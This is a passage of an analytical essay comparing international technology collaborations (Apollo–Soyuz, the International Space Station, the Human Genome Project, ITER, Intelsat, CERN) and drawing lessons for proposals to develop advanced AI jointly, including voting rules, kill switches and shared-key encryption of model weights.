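In 1963 the United States was mostly racing alone to land on the Moon, since the Soviet government did not approve a landing programme until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress. Yet when Khrushchev said he was not racing, the American government treated it as a trick to slow Apollo down, and Kennedy said the landing would go ahead whatever the Russians did. The Harvard Crimson's *Moon Shot* (1963) complained that the administration wanted to keep using the word "race" regardless of what the Soviet Union intended. A government worried about its rival should slow down when it hears that the rival is not racing, and by that test Apollo had acquired other motives. But Khrushchev's statement was poor evidence of Soviet plans, and he did approve a landing less than a year later.

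Sharing was hard partly because only one country could be first. Suppose being first is worth 10 in prestige and being second −10, while landing together is worth 0 but saves each country money. A country that thinks it has a chance p of winning can expect 20p − 10 from racing. At even odds that is 0, so any saving makes a joint landing better. At 80 percent it is 6, so the leader will share only if the saving is worth more than 6. The follower, with a 20 percent chance, expects −6 and should prefer to share even without a saving.

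Another obstacle was that the rockets were based on missiles. The Soviet rocket that launched Gagarin was a version of the country's first intercontinental missile, and the American Gemini spacecraft flew on a converted Titan missile. Putting one country's spacecraft on the other's rocket would have meant exchanging details of guidance and performance and giving foreigners access to launch sites. The Soviet Union was particularly unwilling to allow such access while it was hiding how few missiles it had.

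### Apollo–Soyuz

All these obstacles had shrunk by the early 1970s. American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, which ended the contest to get there first. The Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and now kept them in silos, well away from its space launches. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, which reproduces a NASA history, describes how Soviet officials became receptive to cooperation between the spring of 1969 and the autumn of 1970, after twelve years of mostly fruitless American approaches.

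In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space agreement at the same Moscow summit that produced SALT I. On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews visited each other. Each country launched its own spacecraft on its own rocket. The main thing they had to develop together was a docking mechanism that allowed either craft to take the active role. Critics in the United States called the mission a technological giveaway, but most of what the Soviet engineers saw of Apollo was already public.

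Apollo–Soyuz led to nothing larger for a long time. NASA proposed a visit to a Soviet Salyut space station, but Soviet officials said it was not possible. The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) describes space cooperation as seemingly untouched by the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, while *Soviet Space Cooperation* finds that it suffered. Both are partly right. Scientists kept exchanging medical data, and a joint satellite system for finding crashed aircraft and ships began work in 1982. But President Reagan let the 1972 agreement lapse that year in protest at martial law in Poland, and no American spacecraft docked with a Russian one again until 1995.

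### Why the United States paid Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia had a working space station, Mir, but very little money to run it. The United States had plenty of money, but the cost of its planned station kept rising, and in June 1993 the House came within one vote of cancelling it. Bringing in Russia gave the American station a new purpose and partners with far more experience of long flights.

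The American government also worried that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would go to work on other countries' missiles. Russia had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, a deal the United States said would break international rules on missile exports. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology, and in September the American and Russian governments announced that they would build a space station together.

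The first stage was Shuttle–Mir. Between 1995 and 1998 the American space shuttle docked with Mir nine times, and seven American astronauts lived aboard. NASA paid Russia about $400 million. In 1997 a fire broke out on Mir and a cargo ship crashed into the station, but NASA kept sending astronauts despite objections in Congress.

It is hard to say how well this controlled missiles. The money kept some Russian engineers in civilian jobs. But in 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia for the station because it believed Russian organisations were still helping Iran's missile programme. Five years later it made an exception so that NASA could buy seats on Soyuz.

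### Who owns the space station?

Fifteen governments signed the agreement on the International Space Station in January 1998, and the first module was launched that November. Each partner owns the modules it provides and keeps legal control over them and over its own crew members. Partners mostly cover shared running costs with goods and services. Europe, for example, covered part of its share by flying cargo spacecraft to the station. NASA coordinates the station, and the partners try to decide by consensus.

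| Partner | Main contributions | Share of research use outside the Russian segment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the non-Russian segment, the main solar panels | 76.6% |
| Japan | Kibo laboratory, cargo ships | 12.8% |
| Europe | Columbus laboratory, cargo ships | 8.3% |
| Canada | Robotic arm | 2.3% |
| Russia | Living quarters, engines, Soyuz and cargo ships | None, but it keeps the use of its own segment |

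The partners must share the information needed to fit the modules together and operate them safely, but they can withhold detailed design and manufacturing data. A country can therefore take part without teaching the others how to build its rockets. The joint project runs alongside national ones, and the partners work together less closely than in the Manhattan Project, where British scientists worked inside American laboratories.

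The International Space Station makes its partners dependent on one another in orbit, which NASA had refused in 1964. The Russian segment has the main engines that keep the station from sinking towards the Earth. The American segment supplies much of the electricity and has the gyroscopes that normally keep the station pointing the right way. Russia's lack of money delayed the station's living quarters by about two years. Between the last shuttle flight in 2011 and the first crewed flight by the American company SpaceX in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz.

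### After the invasion of Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the head of Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. In July his successor said Russia would leave the station after 2024. But the same month, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that each country would always have someone aboard to run its segment. Russia later agreed to stay until 2028.

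After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Space Agency kept working with it on the International Space Station but not on ExoMars, a Mars rover they were due to launch together that September. The agency suspended the ExoMars partnership within weeks and ended it in July. Neither project was military, and Europe disapproved of the war equally in both cases. The difference was that the rover was still on the ground, so Europe could wait and replace the Russian parts, whereas separating the two halves of the station would probably have meant losing it.

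Mutual dependence therefore held the partners together only after they had built the station, and it would not have persuaded anyone to start one in 2022. The United States has also been reducing its dependence, first with SpaceX's crew flights and then by using American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit.

### Did cooperation in space improve relations?

The shared projects mostly followed better relations. Kennedy's second offer came after the test ban treaty, Apollo–Soyuz came with SALT I, and the space station came after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to NASA's 1964 summary of the Soviet position, Soviet officials had said that significant cooperation had to wait for a better political atmosphere, including disarmament.

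If shared projects strongly improved relations on their own, relations should have held up better after them. Within five years of Apollo–Soyuz, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States boycotted the Moscow Olympics. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 while its cosmonauts were living with Americans on the International Space Station. Relations might have been even worse without these projects, but there is no good way to test that.

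Earlier joint projects made later ones easier. The docking mechanism that the shuttle used at Mir descended from the one used in Apollo–Soyuz, and the space station drew on working habits from Shuttle–Mir. These benefits depend on the two governments wanting to work together again.

### The Moon again

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, who objected to Chinese espionage and human rights abuses. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese companies without specific approval from Congress. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. Like the ban of 1963, it is a condition on NASA's funding, but Congress has kept renewing it.

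The amendment stopped most of the small exchanges between the United States and China, of the kind that the United States and the Soviet Union had kept up even when relations were bad. It did not cause China to build its own station, which China had been planning since 1992 and completed in 2022.

Two groups of countries now have plans for the Moon. The United States and seven others signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020, and more than 50 countries had signed by the end of 2025. The accords are non-binding principles, such as publishing scientific data and helping astronauts in distress. Signing them does not give a country a share in Artemis, the NASA-led programme to return to the Moon. NASA makes separate agreements on hardware. Russia's space chief complained in 2020 that the American plans were too centred on the United States.

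In March 2021 Russia and China agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station, with a basic version due by about 2035. About a dozen other countries have joined. Russia chose this partnership almost a year before it invaded Ukraine, so the division began before the war, which then deepened it. China is the much stronger partner. Russia's Luna-25 probe crashed into the Moon in August 2023, while a Chinese probe brought back the first samples from the far side in June 2024.

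As of October 2026, neither group had landed anyone on the Moon. China aims to do so by 2030, and in December 2025 President Trump set 2028 as the American target. Landing first this time matters less than it did in 1969, but both governments still attach prestige to it, and going together would require each to show the other a good deal of advanced technology.

The division is incomplete. Thailand has joined both groups. In 2025 China agreed to lend Moon rocks to researchers at two American universities. That year its space agency also contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own.

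## How do companies compare with intergovernmental projects?

Governments built the International Space Station without expecting to make money from it. When a technology looks profitable, companies may develop it too, sometimes in competition with a project funded by several governments. This happened with the human genome and is happening with fusion power. In satellite communications, however, an intergovernmental organisation, Intelsat, dominated for years before its members turned it into a company. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has never had a commercial rival.

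These cases are imperfect comparisons because companies tend to enter a field after public research has solved some of the hardest problems. This makes them look faster and cheaper than they would have been starting from nothing.

### The race to sequence the human genome

Sequencing a genome means working out the order of the chemical letters in its DNA. The human genome has about three billion of them. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was scheduled to finish by 2005. It was a loose consortium of laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China, funded by governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years.

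According to Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the public project responded by moving its deadline forward to 2003 and deciding to publish a rough draft first, although it had previously aimed for a near-perfect sequence. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, while the public project continued and declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

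Many observers credit Celera with the speed-up, and they are probably at least partly right. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement. But much faster sequencing machines came onto the market at about the same time. Celera's parent company made the machines and sold them to both sides, so it stood to profit from the race whoever won.

The American institute that led the public project later estimated that the public draft of the genome alone had cost about $300 million worldwide, which is close to what Celera spent. The whole project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, but that covered 13 years of work, including mapping the genome, developing methods and sequencing simpler organisms such as yeast.

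Celera also used the public project's data. Under rules agreed in Bermuda in 1996, the public laboratories posted their sequences online within 24 hours, so Celera could download them. Sequencers read each stretch of DNA several times to correct errors and fit the pieces together. According to Celera's 2001 paper, its own readings covered the genome about 5.1 times, and the public data it added covered it another 2.9 times. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera could not have assembled the genome without the public data, which Celera's scientists denied. The data helped Celera in either case, and the public project got little in return until 2001.

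### How Celera's rights affected later research

Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research. But nobody could pass it on, and a company that wanted to make a product from it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. These customers knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

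Celera had sequenced 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6 percent of the total. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

This gap might exist only because the public project had gone after medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less interesting ones. Williams therefore compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it came out. Scientists soon knew more about the genes released in 2002, and they still did several years later. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each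 extra year under Celera's control. Overall, Williams estimates the loss at 20 to 30 percent of later research and product development, and the journal version, Williams (2013), gives the same range.

A 20 to 30 percent loss of research on 6 percent of genes is less than 2 percent of all research on genes, or even less if Celera's genes were less interesting. If Celera's entry led to the rest of the genome being sequenced even a few months sooner, the public may well have gained overall. Williams does not try to settle whether it did, but she suggests that a government could have paid Celera to put its genes in the public domain, which would have kept the incentive to enter the race without the restrictions.

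### ITER

A fusion reactor would make electricity from the energy released by joining light atoms, the same process that powers the Sun. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev called for countries to work on fusion together. Hydrogen bombs also use fusion, but the reactor research was about how to hold a very hot gas in place with magnets. This research had so little military value that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped keeping it secret in 1958.

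The joint reactor, ITER, is under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and India. The United States left the project in the late 1990s, when Congress objected to the cost, and returned in 2003. The members then argued for about 18 months over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. France got it after Europe offered Japan extra contracts and staff posts. The members signed the treaty in 2006, 21 years after the summit.

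Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the project's estimated cost had reached about €15 billion by 2010. The date for first plasma, when the machine first holds a hot gas, slipped from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020 and then to 2025. In 2014 an independent report warned of "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. The latest schedule, announced in 2024, puts the start of research in 2034 and adds €5 billion to the cost.

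ITER's latest delay is better measured as three or four years than as the nine between 2025 and 2034, because the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test with little scientific value (ITER, 2024). The magnets should now reach full energy in 2036 instead of 2033, and the reactor should start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power station would use, in 2039 instead of 2035. These delays add to all the earlier ones.

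### Why ITER is slow

ITER's members mostly contribute parts instead of money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, the American share is about 9 percent and consists of research, design and hardware for 12 of the reactor's systems. Europe covers nearly half of the project and the other members about 9 percent each. This arrangement lets each government spend its contribution at home and gives its own industry practice in building a reactor. The members even divided single components, with Europe making five of the nine sections of the steel chamber that holds the gas and South Korea making the other four.

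One late part can hold up everything that comes after it. If a stage of assembly needs a part from each of ITER's seven members, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven parts arrive on time is 48 percent. A company could switch suppliers or pay for overtime, but ITER's managers don't control most of the contracts.

All of ITER's members must also agree to the most important decisions, including any change in how they divide the cost. If one member's part does not fit another's, someone has to pay to fix it, and either member can refuse to renegotiate how the cost is divided. Contributions in kind also make ITER's total cost hard to estimate, because each government counts its spending differently. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, while ITER's own estimate was about $22 billion.

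In a presentation, Becoulet, one of ITER's senior managers, blamed the new schedule on late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Contributions in kind probably worsened the delivery and quality problems. But companies also make unrealistic plans, and any developer of a first large fusion reactor would have had to satisfy a nuclear regulator.

Some of the delay was also sensible. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a first plasma in 2025 would have meant running a machine with known defects. ITER's managers decided to repair it first, and to line the chamber with tungsten because beryllium might have failed. A developer in a close race might have switched the machine on anyway. ITER's director-general has since reported that work on the chamber was slightly ahead of the new schedule, with two sections installed (Barabaschi, 2025).

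### Private fusion companies

Investors have become much more interested in fusion while ITER has been under construction. The industry raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) reports that the industry's survey covered 56 companies, up from 23 in 2021.

 

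No fusion company had reached breakeven by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026). Breakeven is the point at which a reactor releases as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel. The best-funded company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has raised about $3 billion and says that its experimental reactor, SPARC, is about 75 percent complete. About 70 percent of companies still expect a fusion plant to be selling electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). ITER's schedule has been wrong several times, and there is no strong reason to trust the companies' schedules more.

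Companies have the advantage that they can try many designs and abandon the bad ones. Six companies joined the survey this year and three withdrew, according to the Nuclear Industry Association. ITER's members settled its basic design around 2001, before manufacturers could supply enough of a newer superconducting tape that allows stronger magnets. SPARC uses this tape, so it can be much smaller than ITER.

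But the companies owe a great deal to public research. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor that Soviet physicists invented in the 1950s, and Commonwealth grew out of an MIT laboratory that had government funding for decades. Proxima Fusion, which raised $518 million in the past year, came out of a German public institute. Inertia Enterprises, which raised $450 million, is developing the laser method used at the National Ignition Facility, an American government laboratory that in December 2022 became the first to get more energy from fusion fuel than its lasers had put in. Governments paid for the research when it was decades from making money, and investors joined once some designs looked promising.

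Each ITER member has access to all the know-how the project generates, though most pay for less than a tenth of the project. The companies keep much more of their know-how to themselves. Yet sharing through ITER has not stopped its members from competing. China is building its own tokamak in Hefei. The American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) puts the American share of private fusion investment at about 53 percent, with China second. ITER runs alongside national projects, and its members gave up very little to join.

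### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat shows that an intergovernmental project can be quick. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in crewed spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government wanted a quick victory in space, influence in developing countries, and an alternative to a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to develop a global satellite system with other countries.

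The terms are in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which opened for signature in August 1964. Each member paid a share of the cost, then estimated at $200 million, and had votes equal to its share:

| Members | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France and West Germany | 6.1% each |
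| Other European members | 9.9% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% together |

The United States could block any decision and could outvote everyone else on routine matters. But major decisions, such as the choice of satellite and the budget, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. The European members had 30.5 points, so they could block a decision if they voted together. After 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 points beyond the American votes, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together. The Europeans could therefore delay the first global system but not stop it. Countries that joined later could have at most 17 percent of the votes, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6 percent.

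Forethought finds that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They also knew that Intelsat's initial terms were temporary. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped each member's share of the votes at 40 percent and ended Comsat's role as manager by 1979.

### Why Intelsat was faster than ITER

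Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, a year after the agreement. It completed its global system in 1969, in time for 500 million people to watch the Moon landing, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

Intelsat's members contributed money, and Comsat bought the satellites by competitive tender, whereas ITER's members agreed in advance who would make which part. Comsat was supposed to spread contracts among members in rough proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. Intelsat also had a single manager and a member with most of the votes. Its technology was easier too. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, while nobody has yet built a working fusion power station. So the organisation of the two projects probably explains only part of the difference in their results.

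Intelsat's members could use inventions from its contracts free of charge in Intelsat satellites. The agreement did not cover launch technology, which is closely related to missile technology. France and West Germany later built a communications satellite called Symphonie, and the United States agreed to launch it only if it did not compete with Intelsat. This condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, so that they would not depend on the American monopoly on launches.

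Intelsat did not stop the race with the Soviet Union either. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. It had little international telephone traffic, so it would have had very few votes in Intelsat. The United States cooperated with allies partly to beat the Soviet Union.

### From treaty organisation to company

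*Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker 2005), testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, describes Intelsat as a monopoly that governments had protected because early satellites were risky and expensive. As costs fell, private companies wanted to compete. President Reagan decided in 1984 that competition was in the national interest, and the first private competitor, PanAmSat, began launching satellites in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took much of the telephone traffic.

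The new companies complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. In many countries, the state telephone company that owned part of Intelsat also decided whether competitors could enter the market. Intelsat's own managers complained that decisions among so many governments took too long. On 18 July 2001, the members turned Intelsat into a company and received shares in proportion to their investments. Private investors bought it in 2005.

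Intelsat was profitable, with a net income of $504 million on revenue of $1.1 billion in 2000 (SpaceNews). Its members gave it up because the original reasons for a protected intergovernmental monopoly no longer applied. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure that the company kept serving countries that depended on it. This body relied on Intelsat for funding, which weakened it as a watchdog. In 2025, when the satellite operator SES was buying Intelsat, the body complained that Intelsat had not been giving it enough money (Warren Communications News, 2025).

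### CERN

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954 to study the particles that make up matter. Members pay mainly in money, according to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results.

Some early proposals for a European laboratory included a nuclear reactor, but CERN's founders chose particle accelerators because reactors had military and commercial uses that governments would want to protect. With accelerators, a government had little to fear from what its neighbours learned. West Germany could join as an equal less than ten years after the war, while the occupying powers still restricted its nuclear research. In the 1960s, CERN arranged for its physicists to work at a Soviet accelerator. CERN hardly faced the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that the openness an agreement needs may also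 help an attacker.

Companies stayed away from particle physics because there was nothing to sell. CERN's council approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994. The collider started in 2008, about three years late, and in 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. No investor would have paid several billion francs for that discovery. Some of CERN's work turned out to be enormously valuable, above all the World Wide Web, but CERN gave the software away in 1993.

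CERN's members pooled their money partly because no European country could afford to keep up with American accelerators alone. Pooling reduced duplication within Europe and helped Europe compete with the United States, although the loser of that competition risked little more than scientific prestige.

Politics has affected even CERN, which could manage without Russia and ended its cooperation with the country in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER, which needed Russian parts, kept Russia as a member. The space station's partners also depended on Russia.

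CERN is a poor model for jointly developing a transformative technology. It was easy to share because its results offered little of the military or commercial advantage that makes governments race.

### Who is accountable?

| Project | Who paid | Who could use the results | Who could hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Governments and a charity | Anyone, within a day | The bodies that funded it |
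| Celera | Investors and customers | Academics, with limits, and paying customers | Shareholders, courts and regulators |
| ITER | Members, mostly in parts | Members | Members and the French nuclear regulator |
| Fusion companies | Mostly private investors | Mostly the companies themselves | Investors, courts and regulators |
| Intelsat, until 2001 | Members | Members, and others who bought its services | Members, mostly according to investment |
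| CERN | Members, by national income | Anyone | Members, with one vote each |

An intergovernmental project may be no more accountable to the public than a company. People could not sue Intelsat, and in many countries its owners regulated its competitors. Governments can regulate a company, fine it or break it up if they know what it is doing. Members of an intergovernmental project usually have better access to information, but may have to persuade the other members before they can change anything.

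ITER's treaty deals with part of this problem by requiring the project to follow French nuclear safety law. In early 2022 the French regulator held up assembly over concerns that included radiation shielding, and it did not need the other members' consent. An international project can therefore be subject to outside safety regulation, though this depends on the members trusting the host country not to abuse its regulatory power.

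### When does joint research produce more research?

Economists have studied a related question about companies, which is whether they do more research when they plan it together. The standard model comes from d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, and some of the benefit leaks to the other firm. If a firm does an amount x of research and its rival does y, the firm's cost per unit is

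A − x − βy

Here A is the cost without any research, and β is the spillover, the share of one developer's findings that others can use without paying. The spillover ranges from 0, when none of the findings spill over, to 1, when a rival benefits as much as the developer that did the research.

A firm's research lowers its rival's costs through the leak, but it also makes the firm a stronger competitor, which takes sales from the rival. In the model, each extra unit of research changes the rival's output in proportion to 2β − 1, so the rival gains overall if β is above one half and loses if it is below.

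Competing firms ignore this effect on each other. Firms that plan their research together, but still compete for customers, take it into account. When research helps the other firm they do more of it, and when research harms the other firm they do less. The amounts of research per firm are

competing: (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

cooperating: (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

where a and b describe the demand for the product and γ is how quickly research becomes more expensive. Cooperating firms do more research when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means β must be above one half.

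For example, suppose that a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. The table also gives the total fall in the cost per unit, which measures progress:

| Spillover, β | Research per firm, competing | Research per firm, cooperating | Fall in cost, competing | Fall in cost, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

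At β = 0.8, firms that cooperate on research and also agree on how much to sell do even more research, 3.8 each. But they sell about 8.4 units between them, compared with 10.4 if they cooperate only on research and 8.8 if they compete throughout. Customers therefore do best when the firms cooperate on research and then compete to sell the product.

### Faster progress or a slower race?

In the model, cooperation speeds up progress on research that would leak anyway. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a short correction to their article, suggest that basic research usually leaks more than work on a specific product. This fits CERN and the early decades of fusion research. When little leaks, competition produces more research, because each firm is trying to take the other's customers.

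Cooperation between rivals can slow a race when little of their research leaks, if they agree only on how much research to do and keep sharing as little as before. In the example with β = 0.2, it cuts progress by about 40 percent. But according to the 1990 correction, spillovers are higher between partners, and β can reach 1 if they combine their laboratories.

This reverses the result. If two secretive firms with a spillover of 0.2 move into one laboratory and share everything, the cost reduction rises from 3.2 to 8.0, so progress is about two and a half times as great. In this example, cooperation speeds up progress once it raises the spillover above about 0.47. A joint laboratory with no limit on its work is therefore likely to bring a technology sooner. People who want to slow the technology down also need an agreed limit, which contributes more to slowing it than the laboratory does.

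The model leaves out a lot, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin acknowledge. It has no prize for finishing first and no risk of disaster, and its firms care only about profit. A state worried about relative gains would dislike spillovers that helped its rival, even if it benefited too, and might refuse to join a laboratory that would make both sides better off.

A joint project may do more research than its members would have done separately and still take fewer risks, because nobody is about to overtake it. ITER's managers had time to repair a faulty machine before switching it on. But this advantage lasts only while the project has no serious outside rival. The Human Genome Project had planned to produce a near-perfect sequence by 2005, but within months of Celera's arrival it settled for publishing a rough draft first.

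## Could states develop advanced AI jointly?

A joint AI project could proceed slowly only if it had no serious rivals, and several companies already sell very capable models. Proposals for such a project differ mostly in how they would treat outsiders. A European laboratory would compete with them. An American-led consortium would try to stop them from training the most advanced models, and a deal between the United States and China would bring the two strongest powers into the project. Nick Bostrom would leave the work to companies and let people everywhere buy shares in them. Two other proposals involve no joint development. One would halt development by treaty, and the other would deter states from getting too far ahead by threatening to sabotage their projects.

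### A European laboratory

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI". *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for such an institution. It would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and help Europe catch up in an industry that American companies dominate. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and close research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

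Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside researchers, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. Two boards of independent experts would advise on whether the work served the mission and when to scale up or release a system, but member states' representatives would have the final say. The laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years.

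Despite its name, the AI laboratory would not be much like CERN. CERN was easy to share because it had nothing to sell, whereas the laboratory would license its technology and rent out computing power. It would also be small by industry standards, with a budget of about €10 billion to €12 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that DeepSeek did well with modest resources. That example is more encouraging for a laboratory meant to make AI more reliable than for one that has to match the best American models.

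This laboratory would run alongside other projects without limiting them, so it could not slow a race and might add a competitor. But it would be the easiest of the proposals to start, because it needs no inspectors and no permission from the United States or China.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a far more ambitious project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States at first had most of the votes. He tentatively prefers this to an American government project, regulated companies or a project under the United Nations, and he expects many of his details to be wrong.

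MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but he leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later.

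The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies could otherwise afford. Members could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations (single calculations such as an addition) unless the project approved and checked that the model could not automate much AI research. A country outside the project that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access to some of the models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

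The United States would keep control of most decisions, share the cost and get first claim on scarce chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. MacAskill admits such threats sound far-fetched today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed superintelligence was close, and that weak threats might be enough because the United States would give up so little under the plan.

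The project would require some things that the present American government has ruled out. Half of its data centres would be in other founding countries, but President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The allies would also have to agree among themselves before the United States could finish developing advanced AI without them. Britain's experience after 1945 suggests that a partner soon loses its bargaining power once the leader can manage alone.

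### Who would control the project?

Each country's votes would depend on how much of the project it owns. The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need five of the other eight founders to agree.

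The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks, because companies and individuals would own shares without votes. If the project counted only the shares that can vote, each share a company bought would raise the American percentage of the vote. Once companies and individuals owned 22 percent of the project, the United States would have two thirds of the votes, or 52 of 78. If the shares reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States would reach two thirds once companies and individuals owned 12 percent. The founders' agreement would then be the only real limit on American power, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out.

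Under the draft, deadlock would also block the release of a model but not its training. Release is a major decision, so it would need a two-thirds vote. The safety policy that governs training needs the same vote, but if the members could not agree on one, the United States could use its ordinary majority to go on training without it. This is backwards, because an AI that could improve itself might be dangerous inside the laboratory long before its release.

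MacAskill adds two physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over. The first is a set of kill switches for the data centres, which the leaders of all the founding countries could use. If any founder could use them alone, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake or out of malice, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a year would be about 9 percent. A research project could tolerate that risk, but a country whose hospitals ran on the project's AI might not. American engineers could disconnect the switches at data centres in the United States, though not the ones abroad.

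The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that unlocking them requires at least six of the nine founders. The mathematics for this has existed since 1979. The key is the starting value of a polynomial curve of degree five, and each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

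MacAskill acknowledges that a monopoly on AGI concentrates power, but he replies that the most likely alternative is American control without any partners. The argument depends mostly on whether he is right about that, because the project would spread power if it replaced an American government monopoly but concentrate it if it replaced several competing companies under different laws.

He also worries that an international project would be bureaucratic, and ITER's delays are a good reason to. His plan would avoid such delays by hiring companies and letting the United States decide ordinary questions alone, so it would be quick largely because the members would share few decisions. Some decisions may also deserve months of deliberation, such as whether to release a powerful model, but a committee would be useless if it took that long to order a shutdown.

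### Would China join?

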